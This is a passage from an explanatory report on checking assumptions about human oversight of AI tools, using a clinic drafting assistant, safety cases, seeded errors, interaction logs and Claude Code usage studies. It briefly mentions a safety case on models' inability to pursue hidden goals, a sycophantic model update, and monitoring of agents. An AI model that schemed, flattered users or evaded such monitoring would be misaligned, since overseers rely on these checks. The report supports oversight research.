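An auditor can learn from that sentence that somebody at the clinics foresaw wrong replies, chose a safeguard and put it in writing, so the clinics can't later claim that review was optional. But the sentence is very weak evidence that nurses catch wrong replies, because it would be true even if a nurse just opened each draft, skimmed it and clicked "send".

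Most of what documents contain about people consists of plans, such as the intended use, the expected users and the oversight. The State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation*, a form on which staff describe how a person will review AI output, requires more than a signature. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this." Higher-risk uses also need concrete safeguards. The form establishes who is accountable and may well make reviewers more careful, but a reviewer can honestly accept responsibility for a text and still have missed a mistake in it.

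In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, but her phone distracted her. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention and also Uber's lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with complacent operators. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, a page of guidance on autonomous systems, states that in recent accidents with automated vehicles, failures attributed to human error may have come from a designer's wrong assumptions.

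### How a sound document goes out of date

A risk assessment that is accurate at release can be wrong six months later, sometimes because the model has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, new data and new tools among the changes that can invalidate earlier evidence. If the supplier of the drafting assistant installs a new model, the clinics' old figures for how often the assistant writes something dangerous no longer apply.

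A change in the interface can do as much damage even if the model stays the same. Suppose the supplier adds a button that approves ten drafts at once. The nurses now work quite differently, but nobody has a reason to edit the risk assessment because a nurse still approves every reply.

The nurses' habits can also change while the software stays the same, and they may grow careless, as the doctors who used the letter tool did.

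*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. The one under review argued that Google DeepMind's models are unable to pursue hidden goals. The review recommends that such a case state explicitly when it no longer holds, in terms of the model version, the deployment context and the model's capabilities. Without a way to keep it valid, even a well-constructed case "degrades silently". Operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy already maintain their safety cases for as long as the system runs.

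Those conditions would work well for a new model, since a supplier can issue a version number. They would also cover the new button if the clinics had described their way of working in enough detail. They would probably miss the change in habits, because nobody announces when nurses start to skim, so the clinics have to measure what the nurses do to notice it.

### What developers disclose about use

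To learn from other organisations that use the same model, the clinics mostly depend on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. Companies earned points on 100 indicators by disclosing specific information. The average score in this latest edition was 40.69.

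Companies disclosed much more about their rules for use than about actual use. All 13 disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit, and the average company earned 69% of the points for its acceptable use policy. The averages were 43% for monitoring after release, 29% for impact and 25% for usage data. Six companies, including Google and Meta, earned no points for usage data. IBM earned 80% of those points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned all of them, so disclosing such data is at least possible.

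The index measures only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still know a lot about its users. Even a perfect score wouldn't help the clinics much, because none of the indicators for usage and impact covers how often users notice a mistake. They cover things like the amount of use, the countries and products involved, the largest customers and the benefits.

The comparison with the 2024 average of 58 is shaky, although Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a deterioration, because 55 of the 100 indicators are new, only nine are unchanged, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. Other facts are better evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency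 in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5. A buyer who wanted to check assumptions about users against these documents would have had no report from Meta and would have had to wait for Google's model card.

### The York review

People who specialise in assurance also tend to study the technology more closely than the workplace. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects from a University of York research programme, ranging from advice on treating sepsis to robots that help fruit pickers. They asked where each project had taken a human-centred approach and where one would have helped. They use "human-centred" to mean studying how people, tasks, tools and the organisation affect each other, which goes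 beyond building something that people need.

Only one project, a study of AI in the Welsh ambulance service, applied a method for understanding the wider work system. Consulting stakeholders was much more common. One team built a neural network to predict how drivers take back control from an automated car, involved users in the evaluation, and called the result human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagree, because the work as a whole did not start from the wider system. The fruit-picking project rated how severe its hazards were, but it was unclear whether the team had considered the whole system, so they may have missed some hazards.

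The figure of one in 22 is uncertain. Three researchers judged the projects in hindsight and give no scoring scheme. Some projects, such as one on detecting wildfires from small satellites, had less need to study a workplace. The count also depends on what qualifies as a method for understanding the work system. The reviewers report that three other projects used a hazard analysis that looks for accidents in the interactions between parts of a system, and that another studied medication management as a clinical system rather than a piece of technology. A more generous reviewer might have counted four or five projects, but most of the 22 would still lack a study of the place where people would use the technology.

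Practical advice has also been scarce. Another guidance page, the University of York's *3.1.8 Human/machine interactions*, asks developers to identify how interactions with people could make a system depart from its required behaviour, but its "Practical guidance" section contains only the words "To be determined."

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, also recommends considering the entire system around an AI component before analysing the hazards of the component itself. Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge. This is a large assumption about people. Preston and colleagues point out that someone who supervises several automated ships from shore can lose skills, lose track of the situation or have too much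 to take in. Any of these problems would leave an operator poorly placed to diagnose faults.

### Finding the assumptions and keeping them current

In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) expect some assumptions about people to turn out wrong once a system is in operation. In their process, designers or evaluators find the assumptions about human interaction, record the context in which each one holds, watch for signals that it has failed, and revise the safety case when one fails.

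The Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram help with the first step. Evaluators use them to examine how features of a design help people anticipate and control what happens in a variety of scenarios, and they draw claims about human interaction from that examination. For the drafting assistant, an evaluator might test anticipation by asking whether a nurse can tell that a message is urgent before opening it, and whether she knows what the assistant does with a photo of a rash. To test control, the evaluator might ask whether she can recall a reply after sending it. If the design depends on her recalling it within a minute, the evaluator has found an assumption that probably wasn't in any risk assessment.

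Recording the context of a result prevents people from applying it to situations it didn't cover. The context for the nurses' review might be at most 15 drafts an hour, the patient's notes open beside the draft, and a particular version of the assistant. If the clinics later give each nurse 30 drafts an hour, they can see from the record that their earlier evidence covered a different situation.

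Post and colleagues intend evaluators to repeat the process throughout the system's life, to update the evidence in the safety case and detect signals that the case needs revision. The clinics could update the evidence every quarter and check whether to revise the case whenever something unexpected happens, such as a sudden fall in the number of drafts that nurses edit. Such a fall is a reason to investigate, but it may be harmless, since it could mean either that nurses have grown careless or that the drafts have improved.

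*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, describes how continual revision changes what a safety argument must support. A retrospective argument supports the claim that engineers designed a safe product. If the developer keeps revising the argument, it must also support the claim that the product will stay safe over future releases.

### From an assumption to an indicator

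Anyone watching for signals has to decide what would count as one. That requires a claim that could be false and that someone can check.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to use safety performance indicators for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that an indicator combines a measurement from real operation with a threshold, and that the developer links it to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim has failed. The average time that nurses spend on a draft becomes an indicator only once the clinics decide how short is too short and which claim they would then give up.

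A claim can be false even when its indicator stays on the right side of the threshold. Nurses could spend 40 seconds on each draft, long enough to meet the threshold, but use that time only to correct punctuation.

Combined with the process of Post and colleagues, these indicators give a procedure that an organisation can follow with its existing documents.

1. List the assumptions about people. Look in the statement of intended use, the instructions and the risk assessment for every sentence about what a user, reviewer or patient will do. Then ask the people who do the work what else has to go right, since the most important assumptions are often the ones that nobody wrote down.
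2. Rewrite each assumption as a measurable claim. It should specify who does what, how often, and under which conditions.
3. Choose an indicator that would change if the claim became false. It helps to imagine the claim failing while the indicator still looks good. If that is easy to imagine, choose another indicator or add a second one.
4. Set the threshold and the response before any results come in. People with a release already prepared, as OpenAI had with its sycophantic update, have every reason to find awkward evidence inconclusive.
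5. Name one person who acts, and give her the authority to do it. A lead nurse who needs a committee's permission to switch off the assistant can't respond the same day.

The five steps are not worth applying to every assumption, because a clinic with 40 indicators would probably read none of them. The clinic should start with the assumptions whose failure would allow serious harm, especially those supported only by the document.

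### Working through "a nurse checks every reply"

Suppose the clinics send 10,000 replies a month, and one draft in 500 was dangerous in tests before release. At that rate, about 20 drafts a month would be dangerous. The clinics call a draft dangerous if following it could seriously harm a patient, for example because it advises someone with chest pain to wait for an appointment. A nurse catches the draft if she rejects it or removes the danger before the reply goes out.

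The claim becomes "nurses catch at least 80% of dangerous drafts". At 80%, about four dangerous replies a month still reach patients. The clinics' medical director has to decide whether that is tolerable, preferably while the claim is being written and before a patient is injured. If it isn't, she needs a stricter claim or an assistant that makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

The override rate, the share of drafts that nurses reject or change, would be easy to collect but a poor indicator. Nurses could change 3,000 drafts a month to make them sound friendlier and still miss all 20 dangerous ones. Rereading a random sample of sent replies wouldn't help much either. If four in 10,000 are dangerous, a sample of 500 would contain 0.2 on average, so in most months the readers would find no dangerous replies.

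The clinics therefore use seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately placed in front of users to measure how often they catch them. Each month a doctor writes 50 dangerous drafts and mixes them with the ordinary ones. The software never sends these drafts to a patient, whatever the nurse does. The indicator is the number that nurses catch, and the clinics respond if it falls below 40.

With only 50 drafts, luck has a good deal of influence on the result. If nurses catch each seeded draft with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that they catch fewer than 40 is

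P = Σ C(50, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 39

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts out of 50.

| True share of dangerous drafts that nurses catch | Chance that a month's result triggers the response |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 70% | 92% |

The threshold separates good review from bad quite well, but it doesn't distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one slightly lower. Nurses who catch exactly 80% satisfy the claim but would still trigger the response in about five months out of twelve, which is a reason to keep the first response small. The lead nurse assigns a second reader to urgent messages that day and has the doctor seed another 50 drafts within a week. If nurses again catch fewer than 40, she switches off drafting for urgent messages. The clinics could also raise the threshold to 43, which would detect more bad months but also cause more false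 alarms.

The indicator can mislead them if the seeded drafts are unlike the real ones. A doctor who invents mistakes tends to write obvious ones, such as ten times the right dose, whereas a real draft might just leave out a question about pregnancy. Nurses may also learn to recognise the doctor's style. Basing the seeded drafts on dangerous ones from the earlier tests would help with both problems. As a second indicator, two clinicians could reread sent replies to messages that mention chest pain, breathing trouble or pregnancy, where they are more likely to find dangerous replies than in a random sample.

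The risk assessment also relies on other assumptions about people, and the clinics treat them in the same way.

| Assumption | Claim | Indicator and threshold | Who acts, and how |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses have time to read the drafts | Nurses have at most 15 drafts an hour in at least 95% of their working hours | Share of hours with more than 15 drafts; respond above 5% in any week | The practice manager adds staff or limits drafting at busy times |
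| Patients don't use the service in emergencies | Fewer than one message in 200 describes an emergency | Emergencies in a random sample of 1,000 messages; respond at five or more | The medical director changes the warning that patients see before they write |
| No reply goes out without a nurse | A named nurse approves every reply | Sent replies without an approval; respond to a single one | The IT manager stops all sending until she finds the cause |

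The last claim is closest to the original sentence, and the clinics can check it completely, but it contributes least to the patients' safety.

The lead nurse records the date, the assistant's version and the nurses' workload at the time next to each result. If the supplier installs a new model in June, she can see that the May results came from a system the clinics no longer use, and she repeats the seeded test before relying on the claim again. If the claim fails permanently, the clinics have to change the safety case. They can strengthen the review, stop using the assistant for the riskiest messages, or accept a lower catch rate and show that the remaining risk is tolerable. The medical director, who is accountable for the harm, should have to approve any change to the threshold, because the clinics could easily lower it to whatever the nurses achieve.

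## Recording what users and the system do

The clinics' seeded test covers 50 drafts a month. An interaction log can cover the other 10,000, because the software automatically adds a record every time a nurse handles a draft, on ordinary days as well as bad ones. But the log consists mostly of clicks, which don't show how carefully the nurse read the draft.

### One record, field by field

Health organisations already keep audit trails, but these may not record enough to assess an AI assistant. ISO's draft international standard for audit trails, *Health informatics* (2026), requires them to record at least the user, the patient, the action, and the exact date and time of each event. An auditor could learn from this information that a nurse approved a reply at 17:42, but not what the assistant had drafted, which version drafted it, or what happened to the patient.

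ISO/IEC is developing a general standard for AI logs, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes common requirements and an information model for recording events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard was still a final draft.

Here is an invented record from the drafting assistant. A patient had written to ask what to take for a sore knee.

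| Field | Sample entry | What the clinics use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case and user | Message 48213, nurse N07 | Linking the record to other systems and to the nurse's earlier decisions |
| Time | 12 October 2026, 17:42:08 | Working out the order of events and the workload |
| System and model version | Assistant 3.2, model of 28 September, instructions version 14, standard settings | Knowing which system the evidence is about |
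| What the user saw | The patient's message and the whole draft; medication list closed; no warning | Judging whether the nurse could have noticed a mistake |
| Output | Advice to take ibuprofen three times a day with food | Checking the draft later |
| User action | The nurse approved the draft unchanged | Calculating acceptance, edits and rejections |
| Time taken | 11 seconds | Spotting decisions too quick for a careful check |
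| Later correction | 13 October, 09:15: a pharmacist noticed that the patient takes a blood thinner, phoned her and advised paracetamol | Finding mistakes that the nurse missed |
| Outcome | The patient took two doses and had no bleeding within seven days | Learning whether the decision was right and whether anyone came to harm |

The draft was dangerous because ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes a blood thinner. But on the evening of 12 October, the record looked like a success because the reply was quick and seemed to need no changes. The clinics therefore have to keep each record open so that staff or software can add a correction and an outcome days later.

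The entry for what the nurse saw also matters. She could have opened the medication list, so this was over-reliance, but the screen didn't make it easy to check. The clinics might do more good by showing the list automatically than by telling nurses to be careful.

The record of a user action also needs to show whether a person took it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's guide to the log that companies can collect from it, each permission decision is recorded with the time, the answer (yes or no) and the source of the answer. The source can be a person who said yes once, said "don't ask again", said no or dismissed the question, or it can be a setting or script that decided without asking anyone. If a developer says "don't ask again" and the agent then runs the same kind of command 200 more times,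 a count of approvals would give 201, although the developer made only one decision.

The same log has a separate entry for each completed action. These entries always record the decision as "accept" because actions the user rejects never run, so an analyst who used only these entries would find that users accept everything.

By default, Claude Code also records only the length of requests and answers in this log, not their text. That protects privacy, but clinics with such a log could never check whether an approved draft was dangerous. They could keep each draft in the patient's record, which already has access controls, and put only the draft's number in the log.

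### Why version and outcome matter most

If the log has gaps in the other fields, the clinics can do only a coarser analysis. They need the version to know which system their evidence is about, and the outcome to know whether the nurse's decision was right.

The model's name is not enough to identify a version. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

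- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
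- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The product changed six times in seven weeks for users who kept Claude Opus 4.6 on its default settings, while the model's name stayed the same. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. A log used as assurance evidence therefore has to include the product version, the settings and the developer's standing instructions.

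If the log includes model versions and their installation dates, the clinics can better interpret a fall in the number of drafts that nurses edit. Better drafts are a likely explanation if the number fell on the day the supplier installed a new model. If it fell gradually while the version stayed the same, the lead nurse should check how carefully people are reading the drafts.

Outcomes are harder to get, though less so in software development, where developers save finished code in a project's permanent history. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) linked logs from almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents to the code that developers then saved, or "committed". The sessions came from more than 700 public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs. Developers committed 59.4% of the code that the agents wrote. The researchers also checked 100 deletions of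 agents' code by hand to see whether developers had only moved it. In 92 of them, the code did not reappear in any form.

Survival is much closer to an outcome than a click on "accept", but it is still ambiguous. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have written more useful code in those sessions, or the developers may have looked at it less closely. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the commits that agents wrote almost alone and 0.15 in the shared ones. The higher rate of weaknesses where more code survived fits the explanation that developers looked less closely, though they may also leave agents to work alone on projects where security matters less.

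When analysts can't observe an outcome, they have to use a stand-in, and their choice can greatly change the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. Instead, a model read each transcript and judged whether the user had succeeded. A stricter measure also required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit or the user's confirmation. The model judged 77% of sessions by apparent novices at least partly successful, but only 15% met the stricter measure. In sessions that produced code, managers did slightly better than software engineers on the stricter measure, perhaps because managers are more likely to say when they get what they asked for.

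### What a log can measure

The clinics can calculate the following measures from their records. For each one, there is a worrying explanation and an innocent one.

| Measure | Definition | What it may signal | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate | Share of drafts that nurses send unchanged | High: nurses approve drafts without reading them | The drafts are good |
| Override rate | Share of drafts that nurses reject or change | High: the assistant makes many mistakes | The clinics have a new rule about wording |
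| Edit rate | Share of drafts that nurses change and then send | High: the drafts contain errors | Nurses add a friendly greeting |
| Interruption rate | Share of turns in which the user stops the system before it finishes | High: the system is going wrong | The user already has what she needs |
| Abandonment rate | Share of tasks that the user leaves without using the output | High: people can't get useful help | The phone rang, or the patient walked in |
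| Time to decision | Time from the draft's appearance to the nurse's action | Short: she didn't check it | The question was simple, or she already knew the patient |
| Change with experience | Difference in any of these measures between a user's early and later sessions | Growing carelessness | Users have learned where the mistakes tend to be |

Counting the characters nurses change would not make the edit rate a better guide to safety, because correcting a dose takes a few keystrokes, while making the tone friendlier may take three new sentences.

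Interruptions are only a small part of how people correct a system. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted a coding agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the work the agent does on it. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, according to labels assigned by a language model. Interruptions can also be part of careful supervision. In Claude Code, the agent can present a plan before it changes any code. Presenting a plan made up 0.1% of the actions in the dataset but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. The developers seem to have read the plan and decided to change it.

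Abandonment is just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported that when a session ran into trouble, 19% of apparent novices had a failed task and no code at the end, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. The agent may have served novices badly, or they may have given up when one more attempt would have worked.

Time-to-decision data needs cleaning before use. A nurse who answers the phone with a draft open may appear to have studied it for ten minutes. Such interruptions make the median safer to use than the average, and the software can also pause the timer after a period of inactivity.

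### How people supervise an agent as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows why it helps to look at two measures together. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could switch to full auto-approval, which let the agent act without asking, and could interrupt it at any time. Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025.

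| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation accounts for both the auto-approval figures and the interruptions. New users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Someone who saw only the auto-approval figures would probably conclude that people stop supervising the agent once they trust it, and the interruptions alone might suggest that people become stricter or more annoyed with the agent.

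This is plausible, but the data don't establish that experienced users supervise the agent well. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the permission prompt. Under auto-approval there is no prompt, so a user with the same objection has to interrupt the agent. The study doesn't report refusals at the prompt, so the total number of objections could have stayed the same or fallen while interruptions rose.

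The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic doesn't break these reasons down by users' experience, so readers can't tell whether the additional interruptions caught more mistakes.

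The effect of experience is hard to separate from the kind of person who gains it. Someone who reached 750 sessions between late September and the study's publication in February had to run about five a day. Such people probably differed from the average new user from the start, and people who disliked the agent had time to stop using it. Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input, and some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting a default setting they never liked. Anthropic also warns that supervision may develop differently in other fields, because software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

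Anthropic's study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse among the developers they studied, with Claude Code asking in about 3% of turns and people interrupting in 3.5–5.2%. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, and the data come from later in 2026, so either difference could explain the reversal.

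The second part of the study covers agents that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic could see these agents' individual actions but could not reliably link them into sessions. Claude estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits, because in manual checks Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But it also notes that a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it, which would make the true share higher. The difference between simple and complex tasks is therefore more informative than either percentage.

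### Why acceptance does not measure oversight

Suppose two teams of nurses each review 10,000 drafts, ten of which are dangerous. Both teams send 97% of their drafts unchanged.

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous drafts stopped or corrected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless drafts rejected or changed | 290 | 300 |
| Total overridden | 300 | 300 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |

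Team A protects every patient and Team B protects none, but a manager with a chart of acceptance rates couldn't tell them apart.

Nor would it help much to follow one team over time. Let d be the share of drafts that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous drafts that nurses catch, and r the share of harmless drafts that they override. The acceptance rate is then

A = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × r]

With d = 0.001 and r = 0.03, acceptance is about 96.9% if nurses catch every dangerous draft and 97.0% if they catch none, a difference of about 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 drafts a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 0.17 points. The clinics would need roughly 460,000 drafts from before a complete collapse of oversight, and as many from after it, to detect the change reliably by the usual statistical standards. That is almost four years of messages on each side, and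 the nurses' preferences about greetings would have to stay the same throughout.

Ten of the 10,000 drafts are dangerous, so a team that overrides fewer than ten must have missed at least one. Acceptance is conclusive only in that case. If the team overrides ten or more, the clinics need a direct measure of c, such as the seeded drafts.

A very high acceptance rate can still be a reason to look more closely, especially when decision times are very short. If N07 approves 60 drafts in a row in under five seconds each, the lead nurse has enough reason to talk to N07 without applying a formula.

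### How logs fail

Records of the same event are often held in different places. The supplier has the draft, the clinics' messaging system has the reply, a phone note has the pharmacist's correction, and a hospital may have the outcome. A shared case number lets the clinics join these records, but some will still not match. Even with unusually complete data, Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously link the session to specific committed lines in only 47.7% of cases.

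The log doesn't record all use. Rao and colleagues report that employees with access to an approved tool may use personal accounts for certain questions. A nurse who is unsure about a rash might ask a chatbot on her own phone, where her manager won't see the question. If nurses do this mainly with difficult cases, the log contains mostly easy ones and the assistant seems better than it is.

Clinics often lack the outcome data they most need. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system may arrive late, cost too much or never become available. If a patient gets worse and goes to a hospital that doesn't share its records, the correction field would stay empty, just as it would if the advice had been good. The clinics should therefore record "unknown" separately from "no harm", and could phone a random sample of patients to find out what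 happened.

Failures are especially likely to go unrecorded when the software records only finished work. In SWE-chat, a session's log never reached the dataset if the developer discarded everything the agent had produced. A language model rated the success of the sessions in the dataset at an average of 73.2 out of 100. If another 10% of all sessions had been discarded and scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. With 30%, it would be 51.2. The clinics can avoid this by creating the record when a draft appears on the screen, so that a draft is still counted if a nurse closes it and writes her own reply.

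A change in the software can also change what a measure means. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code's log recorded some technical failures of the permission prompt as user rejections until an update changed this. A company that installed the update could have seen recorded rejections fall without anyone behaving differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a larger change, with new sessions on several paid plans running in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so users don't have to approve every action themselves. Anyone who repeated the February study now would find far more sessions without manual approval, but couldn't take that as a sign of growing trust.

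The people in the data can change as well. In SWE-chat, the share of agents' code that survived rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in September. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Following the same developers over time would give a fairer comparison.

Finally, people change their behaviour when a measure becomes a target. Attendees at the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe mentioned Goodhart's law, by which a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. If the clinics required nurses to edit at least 10% of drafts, nurses could comply by adding only "Kind regards". The attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. The clinics risk this because their software counts acceptance automatically,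 while someone has to phone patients to learn about outcomes.

It helps to use these measures to choose which records to read, and to keep them out of nurses' performance reviews. Each week the lead nurse could pull medication drafts that someone approved unchanged in under 15 seconds, plus a few that took longer to approve, for comparison. Her list would have included the ibuprofen reply, but only after the pharmacist had phoned.

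## Measuring rare problems in large numbers of conversations

The clinics' lead nurse can read a few dozen records a week. A company whose chatbot has millions of conversations a day could read only a tiny fraction of them, and many contain things the user has told nobody else. A random sample would also contain few examples of rare problems, as with the clinics' sent replies.

Developers therefore have a language model do most of the reading. They draw a sample of conversations, have the model summarise or label each one while leaving out identifying details, group similar conversations, discard small groups, and have people check some of the results.

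### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio is the model for much of this work. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A language model describes each conversation, for example by its topic or the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into clusters.
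3. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads sample conversations from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. That includes details that could identify a small village or a 15-person business.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

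A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result supports findings about common uses, such as the finding that more than 10% of a million real conversations were about developing websites and mobile apps. It is much weaker evidence about rare problems, because a conversation with dangerous advice about a medicine has the same topic as hundreds of harmless ones. A tool could sort every topic correctly and still miss the dangerous advice.

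Clusters are most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to look for. Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to produce spam, and banned them.

The rule against small clusters protects privacy, but it also hides rare problems. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations. In a sample of 100,000, a problem that affects 0.03% of conversations would appear in about 30, so Clio would discard the cluster even if it had grouped them perfectly. A sample of a million would contain about 300, which is above the minimum. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

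Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster, so people still have to investigate, and they can read only so much. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages people send to ChatGPT.

### A mathematical limit on what the results reveal

Clio's privacy depends largely on a model following instructions, which models sometimes fail to do. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack meant to extract private information from this kind of summary. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, built by researchers at Google, with a privacy guarantee that holds even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

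The guarantee is called differential privacy, and it limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. An analysis M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if for every set of possible results E

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.04, so adding someone's conversation to the data can make any result at most about 4% more likely. A reader of the results then learns almost nothing about whether the conversation was in the data, let alone what it contained.

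Analysts do this by adding random noise, which distorts counts of rare problems the most. For a single count with ε = 0.1, the noise is typically about ten conversations in either direction. That makes no practical difference to a count of 20,000, but a count of 12 could easily come out as 2 or 25.

Urania adds noise when it forms the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each one. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations, so it has no private details to repeat.

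Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified version of Clio on the same public dataset. Urania recovered 91% of the topics with no privacy noise, 72% with a privacy budget of 15 for clustering and keywords, and only 8% with a budget of 3. Reducing the budget from 15 to 3 also cut the number of clusters from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared, but small ones are the most likely to.

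Google has since used Urania on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. They kept the total privacy budget to 0.04 or less, discarded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and did not look at any user's images or prompts. They found that nearly 80% of conversations in the social and viral clusters involved images of people. In the marketing clusters, humour and memes were too rare to appear in the results.

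The guarantee covers one conversation at a time. For a user with 50 conversations in the data, the privacy budgets add up to 2, so that person's conversations together could make a result up to e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The guarantee also covers only the published results. Google still holds the conversations, and differential privacy does not protect them from theft or employee snooping.

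### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Analysts measure how common a problem is by defining it in advance and having a model flag every conversation where it seems to occur. The model will miss some real cases and flag some conversations that don't have the problem. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of conversations without the problem that it leaves unflagged.

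Suppose the supplier of the drafting assistant also runs a chatbot for patients that talks someone out of taking a prescribed medicine in 0.1% of conversations. The supplier runs a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity on a million conversations.

| | Real cases | Harmless conversations | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
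| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 0.59% of conversations, almost six times the true share, and only 15% of the conversations it flags are real cases. It wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 200, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every real case.

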